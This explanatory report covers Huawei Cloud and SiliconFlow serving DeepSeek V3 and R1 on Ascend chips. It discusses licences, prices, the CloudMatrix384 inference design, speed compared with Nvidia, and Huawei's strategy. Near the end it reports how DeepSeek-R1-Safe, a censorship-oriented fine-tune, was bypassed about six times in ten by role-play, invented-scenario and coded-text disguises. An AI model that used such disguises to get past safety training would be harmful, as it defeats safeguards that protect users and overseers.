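# Huawei Cloud's hosting of DeepSeek on Ascend chips and what it meant for Pangu

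## The February 2025 launch and the parties to it

On Saturday 1 February 2025, during the Lunar New Year holiday, Huawei Cloud and the Beijing start-up SiliconFlow launched a service that let customers use two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei Cloud is the arm of Huawei Technologies, the Chinese telecoms equipment group, that rents out computing power and software over the internet. Ascend is Huawei's line of AI chips, which the company calls neural processing units (NPUs) and sells as an alternative to Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, developed the two models. They competed with Pangu, the family of large models that Huawei had been releasing under its own name since 2021.

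The February 2025 announcement named two partners, and DeepSeek was not one of them. Twenty-two months later, DeepSeek and Huawei are much more closely connected. DeepSeek itself now serves a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on Ascend and has published the code it uses, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade in which each company supplies what the other lacks: DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs, and Huawei, though it has Pangu, has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips.

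### What the service consisted of

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights until its predictions are good. The finished model then answers requests, which is called inference. Training and inference can use different makes of chip. According to the figure cited in TechRadar's *Nvidia out?*, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with reduced capability to satisfy American export rules. The February service only ran inference, so it could show that Ascend chips run DeepSeek's models, but not whether they could train one.

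DeepSeek released V3, its general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024 and R1 in January. It made R1 by training V3's base version further, so that the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Both have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion to process each token (a word or piece of a word). *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that in this design, known as a mixture of experts, a small gating network picks a few of the model's many sub-networks, or "experts", for each piece of input. Because the two models share this structure, the work of adapting V3 to a chip carried over to R1. Modelers' *DeepSeek在昇腾上的模型部署* (2025), a Chinese guide to deploying DeepSeek on Ascend, gives one procedure for both.

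SiliconFlow writes software that runs other organizations' published models efficiently on various manufacturers' chips, and it charges developers for access. Under this arrangement, called model-as-a-service, a customer's program sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back, and the customer pays by the token without renting or running a server. Yuan Jinhui, a former Microsoft Research Asia scientist, started the company in August 2023 with colleagues from his earlier venture, Oneflow, after the delivery company Meituan had bought Oneflow. According to Hu's *SiliconFlow does AI integration*, the team moved from training models to running them. In the February launch, SiliconFlow hosted the models and set the prices, while Huawei Cloud supplied the machines. Jiang's *Huawei cloud unit powers DeepSeek models in China’s bid for AI autonomy* reports that engineers from both companies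 worked through the holiday to get the service running.

### Why a competitor could host the models

Huawei and SiliconFlow did not need to ask DeepSeek for permission, because DeepSeek had already given it to everyone. Both models have open weights, meaning that DeepSeek published the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. A developer can publish weights and still forbid commercial use, but the terms for both models, though different, allowed what Huawei and SiliconFlow did.

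DeepSeek released V3 under a licence it had written for its own models (DeepSeek, 2023). The licence grants a worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable right to reproduce and distribute the model, and it expressly covers hosting the model for third parties over the internet. Its restrictions on use prohibit, for instance, military use and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, and a host must include these restrictions in its contracts with customers. The licence also withholds the right to use DeepSeek's trademarks and forbids any suggestion of DeepSeek's endorsement, but it has no clause excluding competitors. DeepSeek also confirmed that it allowed commercial use on the V3 page at Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models.

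R1 came with fewer restrictions. DeepSeek released its code and weights under the MIT License, a short standard licence that permits nearly any use as long as the copyright notice stays in place. In its Chinese announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, DeepSeek said it chose this licence because non-standard ones burdened developers, who had to work out what each one meant. Huawei could therefore build a business on R1 without paying a fee or applying for permission, and DeepSeek could not later revoke the rights to that release. Neither licence gave Huawei any claim on the next model.

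### How SiliconFlow came to Ascend

SiliconFlow's more obvious option was to rent Nvidia machines. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, advised Yuan to prepare up to 80 Nvidia H800 servers, but Yuan declined. They would have cost five to six million yuan a month, or 60 to 72 million yuan (about eight to ten million dollars) a year, for a start-up that investors valued at around $200 million in early 2025. After R1 made DeepSeek famous and demand surged, Yuan turned to Huawei.

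The Chinese technology site 36Kr gives that order of events, with Ascend as the answer to a sudden rush. Other accounts put the start earlier. The business outlet Yicai, in a report that 陳 relayed for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, cited an unnamed insider who said that SiliconFlow was already discussing deployment with the Ascend side on 26 December, the day V3 came out. The digest attached to Caixin's *Boost Inference to Follow in DeepSeek’s Footsteps, AI Veteran Tells Chinese Firms* (2025) reports that SiliconFlow was serving V3 on Ascend in December, and that it had chosen Huawei's chips over Nvidia's because of cost.

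Caixin's version is the least credible. It comes from an AI-generated digest and conflicts with the company's own log. SiliconFlow's *Release notes* (2026) lists both V3 and R1 as new models on 1 February 2025, 37 days after V3's release. The other two accounts can both be true. Talks in December would have required little commitment, and R1's sudden popularity would have given Yuan a reason to commit to hardware that V3's release had not. However, the only evidence for the December talks is a single anonymous source.

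SiliconFlow had earlier work to build on. DeepSeek's V3 page already listed Ascend among the ways to run the model, with a note that MindIE, Huawei's inference software, had been adapted to it. According to Modelers, that support began the day V3 was released. A technically capable customer could therefore have run V3 on Ascend servers before February. The launch made this available for purchase to developers who had no servers.

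### Prices and the first weeks

SiliconFlow charged 1 yuan (about 13 US cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens for V3, and 4 yuan and 16 yuan respectively for R1. A model that writes out its reasoning might plausibly answer a 2,000-token prompt with 6,000 tokens. At R1's prices, the prompt would cost 2,000 × 4 / 1,000,000 = 0.008 yuan and the answer 6,000 × 16 / 1,000,000 = 0.096 yuan, for a total of about 0.10 yuan, or a little over one US cent.

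TechRadar called the pricing "unbelievably low" and contrasted it with the much higher prices at Microsoft and Amazon. SiliconFlow had copied the prices from DeepSeek, which was charging 4 and 16 yuan for R1 on its own service. For V3, TechNode (2025) reported that DeepSeek had a promotional rate of 1 and 2 yuan that ended on 8 February, after which the price rose to 2 and 8. SiliconFlow's V3 discount ended the same night, and its price rose to the same level. DeepSeek was cheaper in one respect, because it gave a large discount on input that its servers had recently processed and still held in a cache, and SiliconFlow's launch list had no such rate. Since the prices were DeepSeek's, they don't show what the Ascend chips cost to run or whether SiliconFlow was making money.

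In the first week, by Yicai's figures, users called V3 and R1 through SiliconFlow several million times and the models generated nearly 10 billion tokens, or between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens per call. That was a lot of usage for a small company, but it brought in little revenue. Even if every token had been R1 output at the full price of 16 yuan per million, SiliconFlow would have earned about 160,000 yuan, plus something for the prompts. The H800 servers that Yuan turned down would have cost well over a million yuan a week. His caution therefore looks reasonable, although nobody outside the two companies knows what SiliconFlow paid Huawei instead.

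Capacity soon ran short. On 22 February SiliconFlow capped V3 and R1 at 30 requests an hour for all users, including paying customers, and at 100 requests a day for those who had not verified their identity, citing service quality and the allocation of resources. The hourly cap was enough for a person trying out a chatbot but too low for a company that wanted to put the model in a product. SiliconFlow removed both limits on 7 March. The attention lasted, and by 2026 the company had more than 10 million users, according to Hu. It ranked fourth in China's public market for hosted models by tokens processed in 2025, though it was not among the top five by revenue.

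### The claim of parity

Huawei Cloud's one technical claim at the launch was that the DeepSeek models on its Ascend service performed as well as "DeepSeek models run on global premium graphic processing units". Pandaily's *Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Other Platforms Launch DeepSeek* carried a version of the statement in which Huawei Cloud credited an inference acceleration engine it had developed in-house. Press reports repeated the claim without a benchmark, and did not give a speed, the number of chips, or the name of any GPU in the comparison.

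Without those, the claim is nearly meaningless. If "performance" means the quality of the answers, parity is expected, because the same weights produce much the same text on any chip that does the arithmetic accurately. If it means how fast one user sees an answer, an operator with slower chips can often compensate by using more of them and running each at a lower load. A buyer would need to compare output per chip, or cost per token at a given speed, which was not possible until Huawei and SiliconFlow engineers published measurements later in the year.

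Neither company identified the chip. Jiang noted this, adding that Huawei's Ascend service could involve several kinds of hardware, from accelerator cards to server clusters. AleksandarK named the 910B in *Huawei Ascend 910B Accelerators Power Cloud Infrastructure for DeepSeek R1 Inference* and credited the South China Morning Post, but Jiang's article in that newspaper does not mention the 910B. The same piece got the prices wrong, pairing V3's input price with R1's. TechRadar, citing the same newspaper, wrote "Ascend 910x", a guess at the chip family rather than a specific model.

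The guess was probably right. The 910B was in wide use, and a deployment guide from CTyun, China Telecom's cloud service, explains how to set up R1 on that chip. According to the guide, running the model takes four servers of eight 910Bs each at 16-bit precision, or two servers at 8-bit precision. Amazon, by comparison, demonstrated R1 on a single machine with eight Nvidia H200s. Because the guide comes from another company's cloud, it shows what was feasible in early 2025 but not what hardware was in Huawei's data centres on 1 February.

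### The other clouds in the same week

By then, hosting DeepSeek was common among cloud companies. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had added R1 to Azure and GitHub a few days earlier, even though R1 was built to rival OpenAI's o1. Amazon had made R1 available through Amazon Web Services. Tencent launched its service a day after Huawei and said developers could get started in three minutes. Global Times' *Tencent Cloud becomes the latest Chinese tech company to incorporate DeepSeek* (2025) quoted an analyst who saw the two launches as a shift from rivalry to collaboration among Chinese technology firms. Alibaba and Baidu both announced their services on 3 February. Baidu undercut the others by letting users try the models free until 18 February, according to Li's *Top Chinese cloud platforms rally behind DeepSeek*.

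Tencent and Alibaba offered quick deployment, in which the customer rented computing power and the platform installed the model on it, while SiliconFlow charged by the token for the model's output. Huawei was in the awkward position of offering a competitor to its own Pangu models, but so were Alibaba with Qwen, Baidu with Ernie and Tencent with Hunyuan. Because the weights were free to download, a cloud provider that refused to offer DeepSeek would mostly have lost customers to one that did.

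The service was unusual because it ran on chips that Huawei had designed itself. American export controls had cut Chinese companies off from Nvidia's best processors, but any paying developer could now use a model that people were comparing with OpenAI's on Huawei's hardware. On 2 February the software company ZStack also announced that its platform could install DeepSeek on customers' own machines, and it listed Ascend among the supported chips, alongside Nvidia, Intel and the Chinese maker Hygon. Huawei and SiliconFlow, however, had made Ascend the selling point of a public service and had told customers that they would not notice the difference.

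## How DeepSeek runs on Ascend chips, and how fast

### What happens to a request

R1 answers a question in two stages of inference. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results for every token in it, known as the KV cache. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model and another read of the cache. Prefill determines how long a customer waits for the answer to start, measured as time to first token, and decode determines the wait for each further token, measured as time per output token (TPOT). At a TPOT of 50 milliseconds, an answer appears at 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

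V3 and R1 pass each token through 61 layers. In most layers, a gating network sends the token to eight of 256 experts, and an additional "shared" expert processes every token. Using so few experts per token greatly reduces the arithmetic but saves no memory, because the next token may need eight different ones. When thousands of people use the service at once, nearly every expert is in use all the time, so all of them have to stay in the fast memory attached to the chips.

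No single chip has room for all the experts, so operators spread them over many chips and tokens have to be sent between chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and SiliconFlow, gives the size of these transfers. Inside the model, a token is a list of 7,168 numbers. On their system, it takes up 7.5 kilobytes on the way to an expert and 14 on the way back. For eight experts, that makes 8 × (7.5 + 14) = 172 kilobytes per layer, or some 10 megabytes over about 60 layers, for each token of an answer. The chips also can't start on a layer until they have the previous layer's results, so even delays of a fraction of a millisecond add up.

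### Fitting the weights into memory

Storing 671 billion parameters takes 1,342 GB at two bytes each (the 16-bit format BF16), or 671 GB at one byte each. The usual 910B server has eight chips with 64 GB each, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a page of instructions for an open-source inference program. That makes 512 GB per server.

This explains why CTyun asks for four servers at 16-bit precision and two at 8-bit. Three servers could hold the 16-bit weights but would leave only about 8 GB per chip for the KV cache and working space. Four servers leave 22 GB per chip, as do two servers with the 8-bit version. Some 910B chips have less memory than the 64 GB assumed here. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)* covers tests on the 910B4, which has 32 GB, and an operator with those cards would need about twice as many.

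DeepSeek published R1's weights in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, but the 910B and 910C have no FP8 arithmetic, so running the model on them at one byte per parameter took some work. *xDeepServe* (Xiao, He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) confirms the lack of FP8 for the chips in CloudMatrix384. For the 910B, the evidence is a keynote by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) lists FP8 among the formats that the Ascend 950 series would add compared with the 910B and 910C. CTyun's procedure for the 910B fits this. The operator first expands the files from about 640 GB in FP8 to 1.3 TB in BF16, then compresses them to about 600 GB in INT8, which stores numbers as 8-bit integers.

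INT8 has 256 evenly spaced steps, while FP8 has smaller steps near zero and larger ones further out. FP8 suits models better because most of a model's numbers are small and a few are very large. In INT8, a single outlier makes every step larger. If the largest value in a row is 127, the step is 1, and 0.4 rounds to zero.

Zuo and colleagues reduce this damage by scaling the weights and the values that flow through the model in opposite directions, so that their products stay the same but the extremes shrink. They also give each token its own scale and keep the most sensitive parts, such as some of the gating, at higher precision. None of these steps requires retraining the model.

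To see how the conversion affected accuracy, the engineers ran the INT8 version and DeepSeek's own R1 service through 16 benchmarks in English, Chinese, mathematics and programming. The INT8 version scored lower on 11 of them, but never by more than 0.73 points. It scored 2.13 points higher on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Rounding probably didn't cause that gain, which gives some idea of the noise in these comparisons. The engineers were testing their own product, but the differences are so small that a customer would be unlikely to notice them, at least on tasks like these.

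### How CloudMatrix384 divides the work

CloudMatrix384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 general-purpose processors through a network Huawei calls Unified Bus. In an ordinary cluster, data moves about ten times faster within a server than between servers (roughly 256 versus 25 GB per second, according to Zuo and colleagues). On CloudMatrix384, connections between servers have almost the same bandwidth as those within a server and add less than a microsecond of delay.

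The engineers used 256 of the chips in their tests and divided the system into three pools. The first pool, of 96 chips, did prefill in six groups of 16. The second, of the other 160 chips, did decode as a single group. The third was a shared cache made up of the ordinary memory attached to the processors in all these servers.

A new request goes to a prefill group, which checks whether the cache already holds results for the beginning of the prompt. It often does in long conversations, because each message includes the earlier ones. The group fetches any cached results, computes the rest, produces the first token and sends the KV cache to the decode pool, which generates the remainder of the answer. Since every chip can reach the shared cache at about the same speed, the scheduler can use whichever chips are free. In a conventional cluster, it would have to favour the server that handled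 the user's previous message. When the cache held 90% of a prompt, prefill throughput rose to 2.28 times its normal level and the time to first token fell by 59%.

Prefill and decode run on separate pools of chips because arithmetic speed limits prefill, while the speed of reading memory limits decode. Separate pools also let an operator add chips to one without adding to the other, for example when customers start sending longer documents.

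Each 910C consists of two dies, or pieces of silicon, so the decode pool has 320 dies. Each die holds exactly one expert in each expert layer. Of these, 256 are distinct experts, 32 are copies of the shared expert, and 32 are spare copies to relieve busy experts. This arrangement is called 320-way expert parallelism. DeepSeek's own decode groups had 144 Nvidia H800s with three experts on each. Huawei Cloud executive Huang Jin compared having several experts per card to a small workshop and having one per card to a big factory, according to the Chinese news site 环球网. A die with one expert has fewer weights to read at each layer and finishes sooner, but almost every token has to be sent to another die.

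To keep that traffic fast, the engineers had the chips write directly into one another's memory and shrink the data to 8 bits before sending it instead of afterwards. With enough dies for 256 experts, sending tokens out took 152 microseconds, compared with 194 for DeepSeek's software on H800s. Collecting the results took 149 microseconds, compared with 360. Huawei's hardware has a clear lead here, which matters more for a model like R1 than for one without experts.

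The system also speeds up generation with a small module in DeepSeek's models that proposes an additional token, which the main model checks on its next pass. Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70% of these proposals would be correct. Each pass then yields 1.7 tokens on average but takes about 44% longer, for a net speed gain of roughly 18%.

### Speed, and the comparison with Nvidia

Decode throughput is the number of answers a chip generates at once, divided by the TPOT. With 96 answers per chip and a TPOT of 49.4 milliseconds, Zuo and colleagues got 96 / 0.0494 = 1,943 tokens per second. To bring the TPOT below 15 milliseconds, they had to cut the load to eight answers per chip, and throughput fell to 538 tokens per second. Each user then receives about 67 tokens a second instead of 20, but the operator has 72% fewer tokens to sell per chip.

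The headline figure for prefill, 6,688 tokens per second, is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load across the experts. In the default configuration, the chips processed 5,655 tokens per second. The table compares these results with the Nvidia figures that Zuo and colleagues collected from DeepSeek and from the developers of SGLang, an open-source inference program. The numbers in brackets are tokens per second for each TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) of the chip's theoretical capacity.

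| System | Prefill, tokens/s per chip | Decode, tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, default | 5,655 (3.76) | 1,943 (1.29) |
| Ascend 910C, perfect balance assumed | 6,688 (4.45) | – |
| Nvidia H100 with SGLang, default | 6,288 (3.18) | 2,172 (1.10) |
| Nvidia H100 with SGLang, perfect balance assumed | 7,417 (3.75) | – |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's profiling run | 7,839 (3.96) | 2,325 (1.17) |
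| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 (2.03) | 1,850 (0.93) |

Huawei's claim to beat Nvidia depends on the bracketed numbers. Per chip, the 910C is ahead only of DeepSeek's live service, which was serving real customers rather than running a benchmark. Zuo and colleagues point out that the two faster decode results used batches of 128 answers instead of 96. That is a weak excuse, because DeepSeek's profiling run kept its TPOT at about 50 milliseconds with the larger batch, and a chip that handles more answers at the same speed is faster.

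Dividing throughput by theoretical computing power favours the weaker chip. The figures imply a divisor of about 1,500 TFLOPS for the 910C, roughly a quarter less than the 1,980 for the Nvidia chips. The ratio is somewhat useful for prefill, because it shows how well the software uses the available computing power. It is less useful for decode, where memory speed is the main constraint and a chip with little computing power relative to its memory will look efficient. The ratio also leaves out the costs of chips, electricity and floor space. An operator who needs more chips for the same output could still spend less overall if the chips were cheap enough, but the paper has no prices or power measurements.

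The H100 and H800 were also no longer Nvidia's best. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025), a set of slides by a Huawei laboratory director, lists a peak of 300 PFLOPS (thousands of TFLOPS) for CloudMatrix384 and 180 for Nvidia's newer NVL72. These totals match Huang Jin's claim that Huawei's machine was 67% ahead of comparable products. But Huawei's machine uses 384 chips and Nvidia's uses 72. Each Nvidia chip therefore has about 3.2 times the computing power, and it also reads its memory about two and a half times as fast. This gap may not have mattered to a Chinese company that could not legally buy an NVL72, and linking many weaker chips very tightly was a sensible approach for Huawei.

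### The production system

Huawei Cloud's own serving system, xDeepServe, is probably about as fast as the system Zuo and colleagues tested. It reached 2,400 tokens per second per chip at 50 milliseconds per output token, 24% more than their 1,943, but the test conditions differed. Xiao and colleagues tested xDeepServe with prompts of 2,000 tokens, where Zuo and colleagues had used 4,000, and 90% of the guessed tokens were right. With the 70% that Zuo and colleagues assumed, the same run would have produced about 2,150 tokens per second and missed the 50-millisecond target. The earlier system had also reached 2,360 tokens per second with a 2,000-token prompt, though with much shorter answers.

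Xiao and colleagues give a more useful result for a workload typical of production. Prompts averaged 13,000 tokens and answers 2,100, and the system ran on 16 servers, half for prefill and half for decode. Customers waited 900 milliseconds for the first token and 34.8 milliseconds for each one after that. This met Huawei Cloud's targets of two seconds and 35 milliseconds, though it only barely met the 35-millisecond target. They give no throughput figure for this run, but it must have been well below 2,400, because the TPOT was shorter and the prompts were much longer.

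Prefill depends little on the network between chips, so xDeepServe can run it on the previous generation of Ascend servers and keep the CloudMatrix machines for decode. Decode is more fragile because its chips wait for one another at every layer. Sending tokens to the experts took 234 microseconds on average in the 2,400-token test, but the slowest case took 1,231. A broken chip can leave all the others in its group idle. At first, Huawei Cloud restarted the whole cluster after such a failure. Later versions can restart prefill and decode separately, shrink the decode group to fewer chips, or repeat a single step after a brief network fault.

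### What a chip could earn

A chip producing 1,943 tokens per second generates about 7 million tokens an hour, worth about 112 yuan at R1's launch price of 16 yuan per million output tokens. At the setting that gives users faster answers, the chip produces only 538 tokens per second, worth 31 yuan an hour, so an operator charging by the token has little reason to offer faster answers at the same price.

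This income has to be spread over the prefill chips as well. For requests with 2,000-token prompts and 6,000-token answers, about 18 prefill chips would be enough to supply the 160 decode chips, and income would be around 109 yuan per chip-hour, including what customers pay for the prompts. With the benchmark's 4,000-token prompts and 256-token answers, supplying the decode chips would take nearly 900 prefill chips. Zuo and colleagues measured the two stages separately, so their 96 prefill chips never had to keep up with the decode chips at full speed.

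Idle time is the larger uncertainty. Demand falls at night, and a service that is busy half the time earns half as much. Long answers also fill up the KV cache, so fewer can run at once. The 112 yuan is therefore the maximum revenue at that speed and price. Huawei has not published the hourly cost of running a 910C, so outsiders can't tell how much of that revenue would be profit.

### The parity claim in hindsight

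Huawei Cloud said in February 2025 that DeepSeek's models ran as well on its service as on premium GPUs. The INT8 tests support this claim for the quality of answers. Comparable speed for an individual user was at least achievable by June, when the 910C matched the TPOT of about 50 milliseconds in DeepSeek's own H800 service. Nvidia's chips still had higher output per chip in most of the comparisons.

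However, all of this evidence came after the claim, and from a better machine than many customers had. Huawei officially launched the hardware underneath CloudMatrix384 in March 2025. In his September keynote, Xu said Huawei's AI teams had worked from January until 30 April to make sure inference on the 910B and 910C "can keep up with customer needs". He also said customers had raised many issues with Ascend after DeepSeek's release.

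Xu may have been thinking of the volume of traffic as much as the speed of the chips, since a service that is fast for a few users can still fail under heavy demand. SiliconFlow's rationing of R1 in late February suggests that capacity was at least part of the problem. But if engineers needed three more months after the launch to satisfy customers, the claim of parity was premature for the service people could buy on 1 February.

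### DeepSeek's own service on Ascend

In April 2026 DeepSeek warned that throughput for its V4 model would remain limited until Huawei shipped Ascend 950 machines at scale (Chow and Chen, *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*). On 1 December DeepSeek published the Ascend version of DeepInfer, the software behind its commercial service, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The chip, the 950DT, handles FP8 directly, so a model in that format no longer has to be converted to INT8.

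DeepSeek released live figures for V4.1 Flash alongside the code. They cover two hours on the afternoon of 1 December, when prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens. According to TechNode, the median time to first token was 277 milliseconds, and the model generated each answer at about 138 tokens per second. Nine out of ten requests got their first token within 459 milliseconds (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*).

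The chips could handle a 98,000-token prompt in a quarter of a second because the cache already held 97.2% of the input, according to figures in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026), a commentary on the release. An average prompt therefore contained about 2,700 new tokens. Such repetition is typical of AI agents, which resend the same long history with every step. The answers came about seven times as fast as R1's at 50 milliseconds per token, but the Flash models are much lighter. The weights of V4 Flash, the predecessor, take up about 151 GB in the compressed version that Alauda tested.

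DeepSeek put the revenue at 117.9 yuan per card-hour. Caixin's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) notes that this figure uses off-peak prices. The two hours fell in DeepSeek's peak period, when prices are double, so the figure is conservative in that respect. But DeepSeek assumed, rather than measured, that the cards run at 80% load. The revenue is close to the 112 yuan calculated above for R1, although DeepSeek's prices are far lower: new input costs 1 yuan per million tokens, against 4 for R1 at launch, and cached input costs 0.02 yuan.

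Caixin also reports DeepSeek's statement that latency and economics on Ascend are in the world's first tier. That seems fair for latency. The economics are harder to judge, because DeepSeek's own table lists a competing card that earns 318.1 yuan an hour and processes about 78,000 tokens per second, compared with the Ascend's 26,000. DeepSeek did not name the card, but 赵 infers that it is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepInfer supports that generation and DeepSeek's published figures for one key part of the calculation show a similar gap of about three to one. ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026) reported in October that DeepSeek earned $38 per GPU-hour at off-peak prices, which is in the same range as the competing card's hourly earnings.

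An Ascend card thus brings in 37% as much revenue as the rival card. It is the better investment if it costs less than 37% as much to buy, power and house, but DeepSeek has not disclosed those costs for either card.

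## How Huawei used DeepSeek to sell Ascend

DeepSeek's weights are free, but companies still have to pay for the machines that run them. In early 2025, running R1 on Ascend took at least 16 of Huawei's 910B chips. The weights and the machines are what economists call complements, goods that people use together, so when one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. Huawei sells the machines, so it gained from R1's popularity even though a competitor had made the model. In September 2025, Eric Xu told reporters, "We are not a large model company, nor an application company," and said that Huawei makes its money from infrastructure (Sun, 2025, *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*).

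The same logic works for Nvidia, whose chips also run DeepSeek, but export controls forced many Chinese buyers to look elsewhere.

Huawei's leaders apparently saw the opportunity at once. *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe, cites a book about Ascend by Fang Xingdong, a dean at Zhejiang University. Fang writes that on 28 January 2025 the leaders ordered Huawei Cloud to support DeepSeek. Within about two days, Huawei and DeepSeek had V3 and R1 running on more than 3,000 Ascend chips at a data centre in Gui'an, in south-west China. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, reportedly spent the whole Lunar New Year holiday directing the response to the surge in traffic. The launch announcement had not mentioned any help from DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's involvement needs a second source.

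### Sales channels

Renting was the quickest way to get customers onto Ascend. SiliconFlow sold DeepSeek by the token from February, and in September 2025 Huawei Cloud launched its own AI Token Service on CloudMatrix384. Customers who pay by the token never have to work with Ascend's software, which customers had found difficult. Huawei Cloud (2025) advertised three to four times the per-card inference performance of Nvidia's H20. That comparison was relevant to Chinese buyers who couldn't get Nvidia's best products, but it is weak evidence of how Ascend compares with those products, because Nvidia had cut down the H20 to comply with export rules.

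Banks, hospitals and government offices often cannot send their documents to an outside service, so Huawei and its partners had to sell them whole machines. Deployment guides helped customers who already had Ascend servers. For the others, server makers offered "all-in-one machines" with DeepSeek already installed, so buyers did not have to convert the weights. Huawei had sold Ascend chips to the public sector before. Xu told Sun that when Huawei had few Ascend 910 chips after the American sanctions of 2019, it sold them only to key national industries and public services.

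Telecom operators were both customers and resellers. China Telecom published the CTyun guide for its own clients, and Xu listed telecoms among the industries that had bought the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, the machine underneath CloudMatrix384. By September 2025 Huawei had installed more than 300 of these machines for just over 20 customers, an average of about 15 each. If every machine had its full 384 chips, that was about 115,000 chips. Xu did not say how much of this hardware ran DeepSeek, so the total doesn't show how many sales Huawei owed to the model.

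### The 70% figure

According to 陳, Yicai reported in February 2025 that 70% of the companies in China that had deployed DeepSeek were using Ascend, counting both consumer apps and services for businesses. More than 80 companies were already offering DeepSeek models to outside users on Ascend servers, and over 20 more were testing and expected to start within two weeks. Another 300 or 400 were preparing to put DeepSeek on Ascend servers.

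陳's article attributes the 70% only to "the latest data", without saying who collected it. The source is most likely Huawei or a close partner, since few others would know how many companies were still testing.

The percentage also counts companies regardless of size, so a start-up with two servers counted as much as a national cloud provider. If the 80 companies make up the 70%, the whole group had only about 115 members. DeepSeek's own service, probably the busiest at the time, ran on Nvidia H800s. The count may also include companies that used only the small models DeepSeek had released alongside R1, some of which fit on a single chip. So Ascend chips probably generated well below 70% of the DeepSeek text that Chinese users received. The figure is still decent evidence that many companies were willing to try Ascend, which mattered to Huawei because most AI engineers had only used Nvidia's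 tools.

### The four decisions of August 2025

Those newcomers ran into problems. On 5 August 2025, at an Ascend industry summit in Beijing, Xu announced four decisions, which he presented as Huawei's response to issues customers had raised after DeepSeek published its models. Huawei would earn its AI revenue from hardware, open up its CANN software, publish the source code of its "Mind" tools, and publish that of its openPangu models. Xu repeated these decisions on 18 September at the company's annual conference.

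Because Huawei chose to earn from hardware, its server salespeople didn't need to care which model a customer ran. If it had depended on selling models, every customer who chose DeepSeek would have been a loss for Pangu.

CANN is the software layer that turns a model's calculations into instructions for an Ascend chip, as CUDA does for Nvidia's. When a new model contains an unusual calculation, someone has to write a small program for it, called an operator or kernel. If CANN is closed, customers have to wait for Huawei to do this, but if it is open, their own engineers can write the operator or fix the bug, and Huawei gets a free improvement that makes its chips more useful. Xu promised that by 31 December 2025 Huawei would open the interfaces to CANN's compiler and virtual instruction set, and publish the source code of everything else, for the 910B and 910C. Under this plan the compiler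 could stay closed.

Huawei needed the help. Xu admitted to Sun that its tools lagged behind Nvidia's and that engineers were reluctant to give up the tools they knew. Some chipmakers avoid this problem by making their products compatible with CUDA, but Huawei refuses to because it could lose access to CUDA. It therefore has to persuade developers to learn something new, and charging them to do so would make little sense.

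The Mind tools, one level higher, include MindIE, which serves models, and MindSpeed, which trains them. Publishing their code, also by the end of 2025, lets a customer adapt the tools to its own model and maintain them without Huawei, which makes an expensive purchase of Ascend servers less risky.

Huawei released openPangu as an open model even though DeepSeek already gave customers a good free one. Huawei Cloud's explanation is that openPangu provides "best practices" for training and inference on its chips. Developers can study a model that Huawei's engineers have tuned for Ascend and copy the techniques, so openPangu can help sell chips even if nobody builds a product on it. Huawei also kept developing a closed version of Pangu.

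### Training DeepSeek's models further

Open weights also let Huawei change the models. On the day of Xu's September speech, Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 it had made with Zhejiang University. The team used 1,000 Ascend chips, and DeepSeek had no apparent involvement, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*.

"Safe" here means that the model refuses what Chinese regulators want it to refuse. This includes toxic speech and incitement to crime, but also politically sensitive content, because China requires public AI services to reflect "socialist values". According to *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the project page from Zhejiang University and Huawei, the team assembled examples in Chinese and English based on laws and "core values", each with a safe answer and the reasoning that leads to it. They trained R1 on these examples and then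 used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for preferred answers.

Huawei reported that the model had a success rate of nearly 100% against 14 types of ordinary harmful prompts, according to *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025). When users disguised the same requests as role-play, invented scenarios or coded text, the rate fell to about 40%, so roughly six in ten got through. Huawei gave the model an overall score of 83%, which it said was 8 to 15 "percent" better than the original R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-235B. Reuters doesn't specify whether this means percentage points. Huawei also said the model lost less than 1% of its general ability.

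The overall score depends heavily on the mix of tests. If it is a weighted average of 100% and 40%, about 72% of the prompts were undisguised. With an even split, the score would have been 70%. The project page has no scores, so the only evidence for these results is Huawei's own claim, although anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and check.

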